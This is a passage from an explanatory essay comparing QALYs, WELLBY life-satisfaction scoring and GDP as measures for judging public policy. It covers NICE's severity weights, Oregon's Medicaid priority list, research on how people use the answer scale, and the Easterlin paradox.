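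The National Council on Disability's *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), a report by an independent US federal agency, favors multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a committee scores a treatment on several benefits and weights each one. This lets the committee consider things the QALY leaves out, but it also creates a new argument over the weights. The council concedes that no single alternative does everything the QALY does, and that many could also discriminate if used carelessly.

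### Severity weights and committee discretion

NICE has also departed from the equal-QALY rule, mainly to favor very ill patients. In the late 2000s it faced strong criticism for rejecting several life-extending cancer drugs. It responded by giving about 1.7 times the usual weight to treatments that added at least three months to the lives of people with less than two years to live.

Charlton and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2009 and 2011, the drugs that passed because of the extra weight gave cancer patients about 12,400 QALYs a year but caused other patients to lose between 18,300 and 27,500.

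In January 2022, NICE replaced the end-of-life weight with one for severity. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, explain how it works. Analysts compare the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those of healthier people of the same age and sex, then measure the gap in two ways and use whichever gives the higher weight:

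| QALYs lost | Share of expected QALYs lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

If a group of 60-year-olds would normally expect 12 more QALYs but will get only 1.5, they lose 10.5. That loss is too small in absolute terms to earn extra weight, but it is 88% of what they could expect, so each QALY they gain counts as 1.2. Children who would normally expect 24 QALYs but will get only 5 lose 19, so each QALY they gain counts as 1.7. Multiplying the QALYs has the same effect as raising the threshold. Under the old upper limit of £30,000, the two weights raised the effective limit to £36,000 and £51,000 per QALY. Under the new limit of £35,000, they would raise it to £42,000 and £59,500.

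NICE chose the cut-offs so that the average weight per decision would stay about the same as under the end-of-life rule, which kept the change from costing the NHS more. Wailoo and colleagues, some of whom work at NICE, found that the average barely changed, from 1.116 in the older decisions to 1.125 in 91 decisions made under the new rule. Keeping the average steady is a sensible way to control a budget, but it doesn't show that a QALY for a very ill child is worth 1.7 times as much as one for somebody with a milder illness.

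Charlton and colleagues point out that NICE is also inconsistent in applying the weight to patients who get the new drug but not to patients who lose services to pay for it, some of whom may be just as ill. A dying patient's QALY can therefore count as 1.7 when a drug provides it but as 1 when the NHS cuts the palliative care that provided it.

Committees can also use their discretion, and politicians can overrule the result. In 2016 NICE rejected Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug, at an estimated £200,000 to £350,000 per QALY. Patients and politicians kept pressing for it, and the NHS later negotiated a confidential discount and bought it. Charlton and colleagues think society may be right to give up some total health in such cases, but they worry about turning these judgments into fixed multipliers. A multiplier is more predictable than a committee's discussion, but it reflects only the factors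 its designers thought to include.

### Oregon's first ranking

Oregon tried to rely almost completely on a score, but the officials in charge abandoned it as soon as they saw the results. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) traces the plan to the death of Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia who needed a bone marrow transplant. Earlier in 1987, the state had stopped covering transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, proposed to insure everyone below the poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank all treatments by importance, and the legislature would decide how far down the list Medicaid would pay.

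The 11 commissioners started in 1990 with a formula that compared each treatment's cost with its benefit. Doctors estimated how well the treatments worked. 1,001 Oregonians valued the outcomes by rating disabilities and symptoms over the telephone on a scale from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health).

DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the list conflicted substantially with the judgment of every commissioner. Treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, note that dental caps ranked about as high as surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal. According to CancerNetwork's *Oregon implements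 plan using prioritized list medical services*, the commission's chair called the list "disastrous", and the computer had also made diaper rash a top concern.

Small benefits can rank this high because the formula ranks treatments by benefit per dollar. In an example from Baron and Ubel, one treatment costs $100 and adds 0.01 QALYs, and another costs $10,000 and adds one QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so they rank equally. If the cheaper treatment's price falls to $90, it ranks first, and giving 111 people a small benefit ranks above giving one person a large one for the same $10,000.

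Bad data may have been just as important. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the 1990 list with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data and with published estimates. The rank correlation with Oregon's data was +0.99, where +1 would be a perfect match, so the commission had applied its formula faithfully. The correlation with the published estimates was −0.08. The list was therefore a poor test of cost-effectiveness as a principle, because its cost and benefit data bore almost no relation to other researchers' findings.

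The commissioners' judgment may also have been partly at fault. Baron and Ubel asked 70 people to rate how much good 16 treatments did, taking cost into account, and then showed each person the ranking their ratings implied. Two-thirds wanted to change it, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. Baron and Ubel's explanation is that people weigh cost when they rate treatments one at a time but mostly notice the benefit when they look down a list. The effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and a person's wish to move it up. Other experts think people believe that saving a life should come first, even when the same money would do more good in total elsewhere. If so, the commissioners would have been right to reject the list even if its data had been better.

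The commission replaced the formula with 17 categories of care. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that barely improve a patient's life last. Effectiveness and cost affected only the order within each category. As a last step, the commissioners moved individual treatments "by hand". By 1991 the correlation between the list and Oregon's cost-effectiveness data had dropped from +0.99 to +0.06.

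The revised list worked well enough to last. The plan began in 1994, added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid in its first three years, and drew few serious complaints about the ranking. Most patients belonged to managed-care plans that could pay for treatments below the funding line themselves. One of these managed-care plans paid $75,000 for a nine-year-old's chemotherapy and bone marrow transplant, a treatment of unproven value that was below the line.

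### Legal limits in the United States

In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan because its lawyers thought the telephone survey might have brought in the public's prejudice against disabled people, in breach of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The commission had to remove the survey results before the government approved the plan in 1993. DiPrete and Coffman write that the commissioners didn't consider their method biased, and that removing the results made the list depend even more on the commissioners' own judgment.

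Several rules limit how public programs in the United States can use QALYs, but there is no general ban. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services bars programs the department funds from denying or limiting care based on measures that discount the value of extending life because of disability. Researchers can still calculate QALYs, and private insurers can consult the results.

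A House bill, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, would go further and stop all federal health programs, and state programs with federal funding, from basing coverage or payment on QALYs or similar measures. It isn't law. The last action listed on Congress Docket is the bill's referral to two committees on June 10, 2025, the day its sponsors introduced it.

Oregon has passed its own ban. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1508* (2024) changed the rules for the state's list, and a supporter's letter to legislators, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, describes the effect as a ban on using QALYs to rank services. The list itself is now ending. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*, the federal agency that runs Medicaid has told the state to phase out its special permission for the list by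 January 1, 2027.

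## How life satisfaction is turned into a policy score

A QALY counts only health, so it does little to help a ministry choose between a hospital ward and a youth club. It also relies on people imagining illnesses that most of them don't have. Life satisfaction surveys avoid both problems by asking people one question about their own lives as a whole.

Since April 2011, the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked people in a large national survey, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer with a number from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Layard and Oparina (2026) report in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask about life satisfaction.

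HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists three more questions from the British survey, all answered on the same scale. The first, about how worthwhile people feel the things they do in life are, measures their sense of purpose. The other two, about how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, measure passing mood. One person's answers can differ widely. For example, the mother of a newborn may have felt miserable yesterday, find her life more worthwhile than ever, and rate her satisfaction at 7. The policy score uses only the satisfaction question, in which people judge their life as a whole. That judgment may still leave out things people want, and it can depend on which question comes before it.

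### From answers to WELLBYs

A WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. To score a policy, an analyst adds up the changes for everyone it affects, in every year that the effect lasts:

WELLBYs = Σ (over people) Σ (over years) (score with the policy − score without it)

Nobody can observe the same person with and without the policy, so the score without the policy has to come from a comparison group. Suppose a charity arranges weekly visits for 400 lonely pensioners. In the first year, their life satisfaction is 0.3 points higher than that of similar pensioners without visits. In the second year it is 0.15 points higher, and then the effect disappears. The program has produced 400 × (0.3 + 0.15) = 180 WELLBYs.

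British officials can then convert the total into money, so that they can set it against costs and against benefits that already have a price. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*, the standard value is £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If the visits cost £2 million, the choice of value decides whether they were worth it:

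| Value of a WELLBY | Benefit of the visits | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £1.80 million | −£0.20 million |
| £13,000 | £2.34 million | +£0.34 million |
| £16,000 | £2.88 million | +£0.88 million |

In 2022 the UK government estimated that raising life satisfaction in the least satisfied quarter of places to the UK average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion. Both figures correspond to about 5.7 million WELLBYs, so the £35 billion difference seems to come entirely from the price put on each WELLBY.

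### Where the £13,000 comes from

Two government economists set out the reasoning in the UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021). They derived the low value from the QALY. The Treasury valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, which had become £70,158 by 2019. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the economists assumed that a life rated 1 is as bad as being dead. One QALY then covers seven points of life satisfaction:

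£70,158 / (8 − 1) = £10,023

The 8 comes from survey data, but there is very little evidence for the 1. A small British study put this neutral point at around 2. The economists thought that was too high, because far more people rate their lives at 2 or below than die by suicide. With a neutral point of 2, a WELLBY would be worth about £11,700, so the choice makes only a modest difference here, though it matters much more for policies that save lives. The value of the QALY has a larger effect on the result. With the neutral point at 1 and a QALY valued at £35,000, the upper end of NICE's new range, a WELLBY would be worth £5,000.

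The high value comes from an experiment in which 282 people each made ten choices between two options. Their choices showed how much income they would give up for higher life satisfaction. The £13,000 is the midpoint between the two values.

The economists also considered estimating directly how much income it takes to raise life satisfaction by one point. Studies of lottery winners suggest that money has such a small long-run effect on life satisfaction that one point for one year would be worth around £80,000, more than the Treasury's value for a year of life in good health. The UK government paper advises against using these studies, partly because the results would conflict with the values officials already use. That is sensible for accounting, since a ministry that priced the same benefit in two ways could get contradictory answers. But it means the WELLBY can't serve as an independent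 check on the value of a QALY. If the Treasury changes the value of a QALY, it intends to change the low value for a WELLBY to match.

The paper is labelled "not government policy", but the Treasury adopted its figures in the 2021 guidance, which supplements the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending. Analysts have to use the guidance alongside older methods. Layard and Oparina go further and call life satisfaction the "implicit policy objective" of the Treasury's system.

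The Treasury published a new Green Book in February 2026. On June 23, an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update the guidance on well-being. Reeves answered that the new Green Book "reaffirms the importance of considering wellbeing" (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). She cited the 2021 guidance as the Treasury's publication on the subject and promised a meeting with a minister about possible improvements, but not a new version. The 2021 guidance therefore still seems to be in force, with a value based on a QALY that the Treasury has been reviewing for years.

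### What adding up the answers assumes

Anyone can add up survey answers, but the total measures well-being only if three assumptions hold:

1. Equal steps on the scale are equal gains. Going from 3 to 4 improves a life as much as going from 8 to 9.
2. A point means the same for different people.
3. Answers keep their meaning over time, so that a 6 this year describes the same level of satisfaction as a 6 ten years ago.

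None of these is obvious. Economists began to doubt in the 1930s that anyone could compare people's feelings, and for decades they largely gave up trying, according to a paper on subjective scales by the Happier Lives Institute, a research nonprofit.

### How stretching the scale can reverse a result

When a survey offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", researchers usually score them 1, 2 and 3. But the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" might be twice as large as the next one, in which case the scores should be 1, 3 and 4.

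| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | Average with scores 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Town B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.80 |

The same answers put town B ahead on the usual scores and town A ahead on the stretched ones. Town B has more people at both ends of the scale, so the result depends on how much its extra very happy residents count relative to its extra unhappy ones. Town A is ahead when the lower step is more than a third larger than the upper one. If town B had more very happy people but no more unhappy ones, no stretching of these scores could put town A ahead.

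Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that the problem is much more general. People who choose the same answer aren't all equally happy, so each answer covers a range of an underlying scale that nobody can see. A common method assumes that happiness on this scale follows a bell curve in each group, and estimates the curve's mean (m) and standard deviation (s) from the answers. But the order of the answers would be the same if each person's true happiness were e^(ch) instead of h, where a larger c stretches the top of the scale more. A group's average happiness would then be:

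e^(cm + c²s²/2)

For a large enough c, the spread term outweighs the mean term, so the group with the larger spread comes out happier, whichever group was ahead before. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead makes that group come out less happy. One of these two changes will reverse any ranking unless the groups have exactly the same spread, and Bond and Lang point out that this almost never happens in large samples.

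A companion paper, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

One of the nine is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that people in a country don't become happier on average as it grows richer. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) examined American data from 1973 to 2006 in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* As income per person rose, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell, and average happiness fell slightly on the usual scores. Average happiness rises instead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But even when Kaiser and Vendrik treated "pretty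 happy" and "very happy" as the same, the rise was too small to rule out chance. Bond and Lang had found a clear rise because their method also allows for hidden differences among people who give the same answer.

The proof shows that a reversal is nearly always possible, but not how much the scale must be stretched to produce one or whether real people use the scale that way.

### How people use the scale

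Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, set out to measure both. They score how uneven the steps of a scale are:

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale.

In April 2026, researchers asked 1,127 adults in the UK and the US the life satisfaction question. They then showed each person a line with a slider for every answer from 0 to 10, and asked them to space the sliders to match how they had understood the scale. The movable sliders started in random positions, so they would be evenly spaced only if the person chose to space them that way. Among the 883 people who passed tests of attention and comprehension, the average C was 0.174, after corrections for people who had meant to make the steps equal or hadn't moved the sliders far enough. About 36% said they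 wanted perfectly equal steps, and very few had a C above 0.5.

Other methods mostly gave lower figures, between 0.12 and 0.17. In one, the researchers told a random group to treat the steps as equal and compared its answers with everyone else's. In another, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in feet and inches.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this "only mildly non-linear". But C is 0.17 if half of the ten steps are worth 1.5 points and the other half 0.5, so some steps could be three times as large as others. Averaging thousands of answers may cancel out some of the unevenness, because different people stretch different parts of the scale.

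To see how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Of these, 28,522 came from 73 papers on well-being, and the rest concerned other survey scales, such as trust and attitudes to risk. For each estimate, they searched for the smallest stretch of the scale that would overturn it. They treated a C of up to 0.2 as plausible.

Plausible stretching can change the sign of only 25% of the well-being estimates, compared with about 60% when stretching is unlimited. Most of that 25% were weak to begin with. Almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level (meaning that chance alone would produce a result so large less than 5% of the time) can change sign.

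Results usually stay significant if the original evidence was strong. Of the main results that were significant at the 0.1% level, 95% remain significant at the 5% level however much the scale is stretched. Of the main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% can lose significance under plausible stretching.

The relative sizes of effects are much less secure. Across nine studies, the effect of unemployment was between two and five times as large as the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income, depending on which plausible stretching of the life satisfaction scale Kaiser and Lepinteur applied. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, a person on the median income would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed if the steps on the scale are equal, but between $186,000 and $312,000 if they are unequal by a plausible amount.

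These are worst cases, because Kaiser and Lepinteur looked for the most damaging stretch each time. Even so, a policy score depends on the relative sizes of effects. A ministry that only wants to know whether visits help lonely pensioners can be fairly confident in a well-run study. But to choose between the visits and a job program, it has to know which helps more per pound, and a modest stretch of the scale might change the answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend that analysts report how much their results change under different stretches, and have published software for doing this.

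An earlier version, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, drew some different conclusions:

| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average C, slider method | 0.105 | 0.174 |
| Highest C treated as plausible | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Signs that plausible stretching can reverse | 18% | 25% |
| Strongest results that stay significant under any stretching | 94% | 95% |
| Verdict on significance | "unreliable" | "largely robust" |
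| Verdict on relative sizes | Can vary tenfold | Can vary substantially |

The sliders in the earlier experiment didn't start in random positions, and people who left them in place and confirmed that choice were counted as using equal steps. That may be why the newer average is higher. The more reassuring conclusion about significance is mostly a change of emphasis, since both versions found that strong results stay significant and borderline ones often don't.

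### Whether equal gains should count equally

Even if every step on the scale is the same size, a government might care more about some steps than others. At £13,000 per WELLBY, raising one person's score by 0.7 is worth the same as raising seven people's by 0.1, whether they start at 2 or at 9.

Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. With the step from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. These answers roughly match adding up the square roots of people's scores instead of the scores themselves, which would count a point gained at 2 about twice as much as a point gained at 9.

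Of the respondents, 21% said the question made no sense to them at all. The survey also told people to rely on their own understanding of each level, so someone who gave the bottom step more importance may have wanted to prioritize the worst off or may have thought that step was a bigger improvement. Layard and Oparina assume equal steps and so interpret the answers as giving priority to the worst off. In another recent study they describe, 300 people chose between gambles, and the results implied far more concern for the worst off. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 was worth about 2 to 12 in that study and more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey.

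### Whether a point means the same for everyone

The Happier Lives Institute puts the second assumption as a question: "is my 6/10 the same as your 6/10?" A simple model shows two ways in which it might not be:

u = a + b × score

Here u is a person's true well-being. A person with a high a is better off than others who give the same answer, perhaps because they were brought up not to boast. A person with a high b gains more well-being for each point on the scale, perhaps because they avoid extreme answers and only use the range from 5 to 8.

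To measure such differences, researchers need questions to which everyone should give the same answer. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues call these calibration questions in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). They asked 3,358 online workers to rate things such as the darkness of a circle, using a 0-to-100 slider like the one the workers used for life satisfaction. Everyone saw the same circles, so differences in the ratings largely reflect how people use the slider.

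Some people gave higher ratings overall, and some used more of the scale than others. After Benjamin and colleagues allowed for random errors, each person's ratings were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's, which supports a model with only two parameters, a and b. People who gave high ratings to the circles and other test items also tended to rate their own lives highly, and these rating habits differed between demographic groups.

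Correcting for differences in how people use the response scale barely changed which kinds of people were more satisfied with their lives, but it changed several results for anxiety. It had the largest effect on estimates of inequality in well-being. The variance in well-being fell by more than half after Benjamin and colleagues removed both these differences and random errors.

The correction is incomplete, because people may use the life satisfaction scale in ways that don't show up when they rate circles. The alternative is to have everyone rate the life of the same imaginary person, but people may fill in the missing details differently. The sample also wasn't representative of the population.

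Some people also answer using only a few round numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this, and that researchers have therefore underestimated how much income raises life satisfaction. If so, it takes less money to make up for a lost point of life satisfaction than their estimates suggest.

### What randomized trials can fix

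If a policy raises someone's answer from 5 to 6, their well-being goes from a + 5b to a + 6b. The gain is b, because a cancels. A randomized trial compares different people, but random assignment gives the groups with and without the policy the same average a, apart from chance differences, so a cancels there too.

Random assignment also gives both groups the same mix of values for b. But b multiplies the effect, so it stays in the result:

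average gain in well-being = average of (b × change in score)

This causes trouble when a ministry compares trials of different groups. Suppose therapy raises teenagers' scores by 0.5 points and better heating raises pensioners' scores by 0.4. Therapy then produces more WELLBYs per person. But if b is 1 for the teenagers and 1.5 for the pensioners, the real gains are 0.5 and 0.6, so the WELLBY ranking is wrong even if both trials were flawless. The same problem can arise within a single trial if the people who benefit most have an unusually high or low b.

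A ministry could add calibration questions to both trials and adjust for the differences. That would be fairly cheap, but Benjamin and colleagues found that estimates of b for individuals are noisy, so the adjustment would work better for comparing large groups than for correcting each person's answer.

### When answers change their meaning

The third assumption fails if a or b changes over time. Someone who reports a 7 both before losing a leg and two years afterwards may have adapted, or may now mean something different by a 7. Patients' ratings of their own health have the same problem. Likewise, if people expect more from life as their country grows richer, their well-being can rise while their answers stay the same.

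There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens. Benjamin and colleagues retested some people after a median of seven weeks. Nearly 90% of the variation between people in how much of the scale they used had persisted, but only about half of the variation in how high their answers generally were had done so. In the model, b seems fairly stable, while a seems much less stable. Comparing a person's answers from one year to the next, a common way to deal with differences in scale use, therefore doesn't remove all of them.

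Researchers could check whether people's standards have changed by asking them how satisfied they were five years ago and comparing the answers with what they said at the time. If people said 7 then but now rate that time a 5, their standards may have risen, though their memory may also be wrong.

Randomized trials also help here, because the comparison group lives through the same years and any change in standards that affects everyone cancels out. But trials don't remove a change in standards caused by the policy itself. Therapy might teach a teenager to stop describing a bearable week as a disaster, which would raise her score even if her life stayed the same. It might also teach her to expect more from life, which would lower her score even as her life improved.

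### The case for asking people

The economist Richard Layard has long argued that governments should aim for well-being and measure it by asking people. He and Oparina argue for measuring well-being itself because incomes and willingness to pay can't capture what it is like to be "sick or sacked". Life satisfaction surveys also let people judge their own lives.

A single question also covers every area of policy. The UK government paper lists loneliness, trust and community relations as things that clearly matter but have no established price. Officials could ask people what they would pay for a friendlier neighborhood, but people are bad at predicting how a change will affect them, and the question draws their attention to it. A life satisfaction survey doesn't mention the neighborhood, so researchers compare the answers of people in friendlier and less friendly places, or the answers before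 and after a program.

Defenders also have evidence for the first two assumptions. Paul Frijters, an economist who helped develop the WELLBY, and Christian Krekel argue from earlier studies that people treat the steps as equal. Layard and Oparina add that when people answer the question twice, their answers vary by about as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which would be surprising if the steps differed greatly in size. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a study in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, homes and health predicted, in nearly a straight line, how likely they were to take actions such as quitting. The Happier Lives Institute, founded by the philosopher Michael Plant, attributes the remaining doubts largely to a lack of research on how people arrive at their answers.

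Layard and Oparina concede that the measure is "surely not perfect" for comparing people. But they point out that life satisfaction correlates substantially with people's circumstances and behavior, which they argue wouldn't happen if a 6 meant something entirely different to each person. This is a good reason to think the answers contain real information about people's lives. However, the correlations would also appear if a one-point rise meant a 50% larger improvement for pensioners than for teenagers, and a difference of that size is enough to make the ministry fund the wrong program.

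## What GDP counts, and what has been proposed beside it

Statisticians calculate GDP mostly by adding up what people paid for things, and a pound is the same unit whether a teenager or a pensioner spends it. This avoids the problem of comparing one person's 6 on a life satisfaction survey with another's, but only by counting a pound as equally valuable to everyone, which is also a value judgment.

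Statisticians can add up GDP by who does the spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption, I is investment (including changes in unsold stock), G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Imports are subtracted because C, I and G include spending on products made abroad. GDP counts only final products. If a bakery buys £1 of British flour and sells the loaf for £3, GDP rises by £3 rather than £4, because the price of the loaf already includes the cost of the flour. If the flour is imported, GDP rises by £2.

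GDP is by far the easiest of the three metrics to look up. A QALY calculation needs a trial, a questionnaire and a value set, and a WELLBY calculation needs a survey and a comparison group. Governments already run the statistical system that produces GDP, and anyone can look up the figure each quarter, except where officials falsify it. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report for the United Nations (UN) by the independent High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, attributes part of GDP's influence to this quarterly cycle. Figures for several of the indicators the group proposes alongside GDP arrive two to four years late.

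A published GDP figure only shows how the whole economy did. To score a new hospital ward by its effect on GDP, a ministry would have to estimate what GDP would have been without the ward, and a single ward is far too small to show up in the national total.

### Kuznets's warning

The American forerunner of GDP dates from the Great Depression. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (US Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) reports that Senator Robert La Follette believed more federal spending would help end the slump, but the government had too little information about the economy to decide where the money should go. In 1932 he got the Senate to order a report on national income. The Department of Commerce hired the economist Simon Kuznets to run the study, and the Senate received the report, *National Income, 1929-32* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1934), in January 1934.

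Kuznets warned in the report that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income. He also complained that people read their own ideas of welfare into the figure. *GDP*, an article by Policy Research in Macroeconomics on the measure's origins, quotes his example of the claim that a nation with twice the income of another is twice as "well off". Kuznets thought this could be true only with "a host of 'ifs'".

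### The value judgments in the sum

GDP adds up loaves, haircuts and bridges by weighting each quantity by its market price, much as a QALY weights years of life by health. A £60 bottle of perfume therefore counts as much as 20 loaves at £3. Prices depend on what buyers can afford as well as how much they want the product. A free online map adds almost nothing to GDP, however many people rely on it.

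A pound also counts the same whoever receives it. The UK Treasury doesn't believe that a pound is worth the same to everyone. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which supplements the Green Book, assumes that the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer, at a rate set by a number called the elasticity of marginal utility (µ):

value of an extra pound = 1 / income^µ

The Treasury sets µ at 1.0, so the value of income rises with its logarithm, and an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. It also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Adding up pounds, as GDP does, amounts to setting µ at zero.

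| µ | Value of an extra pound to someone with half the income | Value to someone with a quarter of the income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in GDP) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 8 |

Suppose one policy raises a cleaner's income from £20,000 to £21,000, and another raises a lawyer's from £80,000 to £82,000. The lawyer's policy is twice as good when measured in pounds. On the logarithmic scale, the cleaner gains 0.049 and the lawyer 0.025, so the cleaner's policy is about twice as good.

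The Treasury uses µ to compare people today with richer people in the future, which is why µ accounts for 2 percentage points of the 3.5% discount rate. The same reasoning seems to apply to two people alive now. Economists who prefer to count every pound equally usually reply that a government can maximise the total and then redistribute it through taxes and benefits, but this works only if the government does redistribute it.

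GDP leaves out unpaid work. Kuznets excluded what family members do for each other because he saw it as part of family life rather than of "the business life of the nation". Suppose two neighbors each look after their own toddler. If they swap toddlers and pay each other £300 a week, GDP rises by £31,200 a year, although the same two adults are looking after the same two children.

GDP includes spending on repairs, such as a glazier's bill for a window broken in a storm, but doesn't subtract the damage. The repair may not raise GDP, since the owner might otherwise have spent the money on something else, but a country that spends heavily on repairs can have the same GDP as one that spends the money on new things. Some economists suspect a vicious cycle they call defensive growth, in which growth brings pollution and distrust, people spend money to protect themselves, and that spending produces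 more growth. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) cites recent studies that provide some support for this idea by linking pollution, distrust and inequality to higher consumption.

GDP doesn't subtract the natural resources a country uses up either. If a country fells a forest and sells the timber for £1 billion, its GDP includes the £1 billion but not the loss of the forest. The High-Level Expert Group gives the example of Eastern Africa, where median GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 a year while an index of biodiversity intactness fell from 73% to 68%. A 2025 revision of the international accounting rules puts more emphasis on sustainability, but countries aren't due to implement it fully until 2030.

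### The defense of GDP

Kuznets was measuring output, and most of these omissions would be faults only in a measure of welfare. A government managing a slump needs to know output. John Maynard Keynes used Kuznets's figures to estimate that each extra dollar of spending raised American national income by about $2.50. If that holds and output falls by £100 billion, a government needs to spend about £40 billion to recover it. Neither QALYs nor life satisfaction would help with this calculation.

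GDP also correlates with much of what people care about. People in richer countries live longer on average and report higher life satisfaction. The High-Level Expert Group was set up to look beyond GDP, but it credits growth with helping to pay for health systems and schools, and so helping people live longer and reducing infant deaths.

The link between GDP and healthy life expectancy is less dependable over time within a region than it is across countries. In Northern America, median GDP per person rose by about a quarter between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy stopped improving in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic. Change over time is more useful for policy than comparisons between countries, because policymakers need to know what happens as their own country grows.

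### Whether growth makes people more satisfied

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that people in richer countries tend to be happier at any given time, but that long-run growth doesn't go with a lasting rise in happiness. O'Connor (2026), in the biographical memoir *Richard A. Easterlin*, credits the economist Moses Abramovitz with naming this the Easterlin paradox in 1979. "Happiness" here means people's evaluation of their lives, usually measured by life satisfaction.

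Kelsey O'Connor, who wrote several papers with Easterlin, defends the paradox in the review that also discusses defensive growth. He argues that researchers should test it by checking whether countries with faster average growth over at least ten years also had larger average yearly gains in life satisfaction. He and Easterlin did this in 2022 with two datasets covering up to 123 countries. The largest relationship they found implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average life satisfaction by one point. O'Connor also cites Nigeria, where GDP more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell.

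A gain of one point in life satisfaction over a century is not clearly a small effect. A country that grows at 3% instead of 2% for 100 years ends up with about 2.7 times the income it would otherwise have had. One extra point for everybody is worth £13,000 per person per year at the Treasury's standard value for a WELLBY. But the one-point gain was the largest estimate, and in the 123-country data the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance in both developed and less-developed countries. That result is compatible with no effect or with a modest one that the data are too noisy to detect.

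Defenders of the paradox explain it mainly by comparison and adaptation. People judge their income against their neighbors' and against what they are used to, so when everyone gets richer, nobody feels much better off. Easterlin attributed the higher satisfaction of rich countries to a head start instead. He argued that the countries that industrialized first also had strong institutions and were the first to build safety nets, which raised satisfaction without depending directly on GDP.

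Critics, including the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers and the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, have disputed the evidence for decades. Satisfaction falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. O'Connor replies that these are short-run swings, though he concedes that the original version of the paradox didn't separate them from long-run trends. The choice of countries also matters. He and Easterlin analyzed 13 formerly communist countries separately because surveys there began only after communism collapsed, when growth and satisfaction were both recovering from a low point. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also removes cases in which the two rose together.

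Easterlin and O'Connor compared six possible causes of changes in European life satisfaction over 36 years and found that only a more generous welfare state was associated with rising satisfaction. *Explaining happiness trends in Europe by welfare policies and economic growth* reanalysed their data, adjusting for each country's initial satisfaction, which is strongly related to how much its satisfaction later changed. It found that GDP growth mattered as well as welfare policy.

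Both sides also have to assume that people still mean the same thing by their answers as incomes rise. The tracking test therefore has no agreed result. GDP is a fairly good guide to which countries are more satisfied, but researchers disagree about whether a country becomes more satisfied as its GDP grows.

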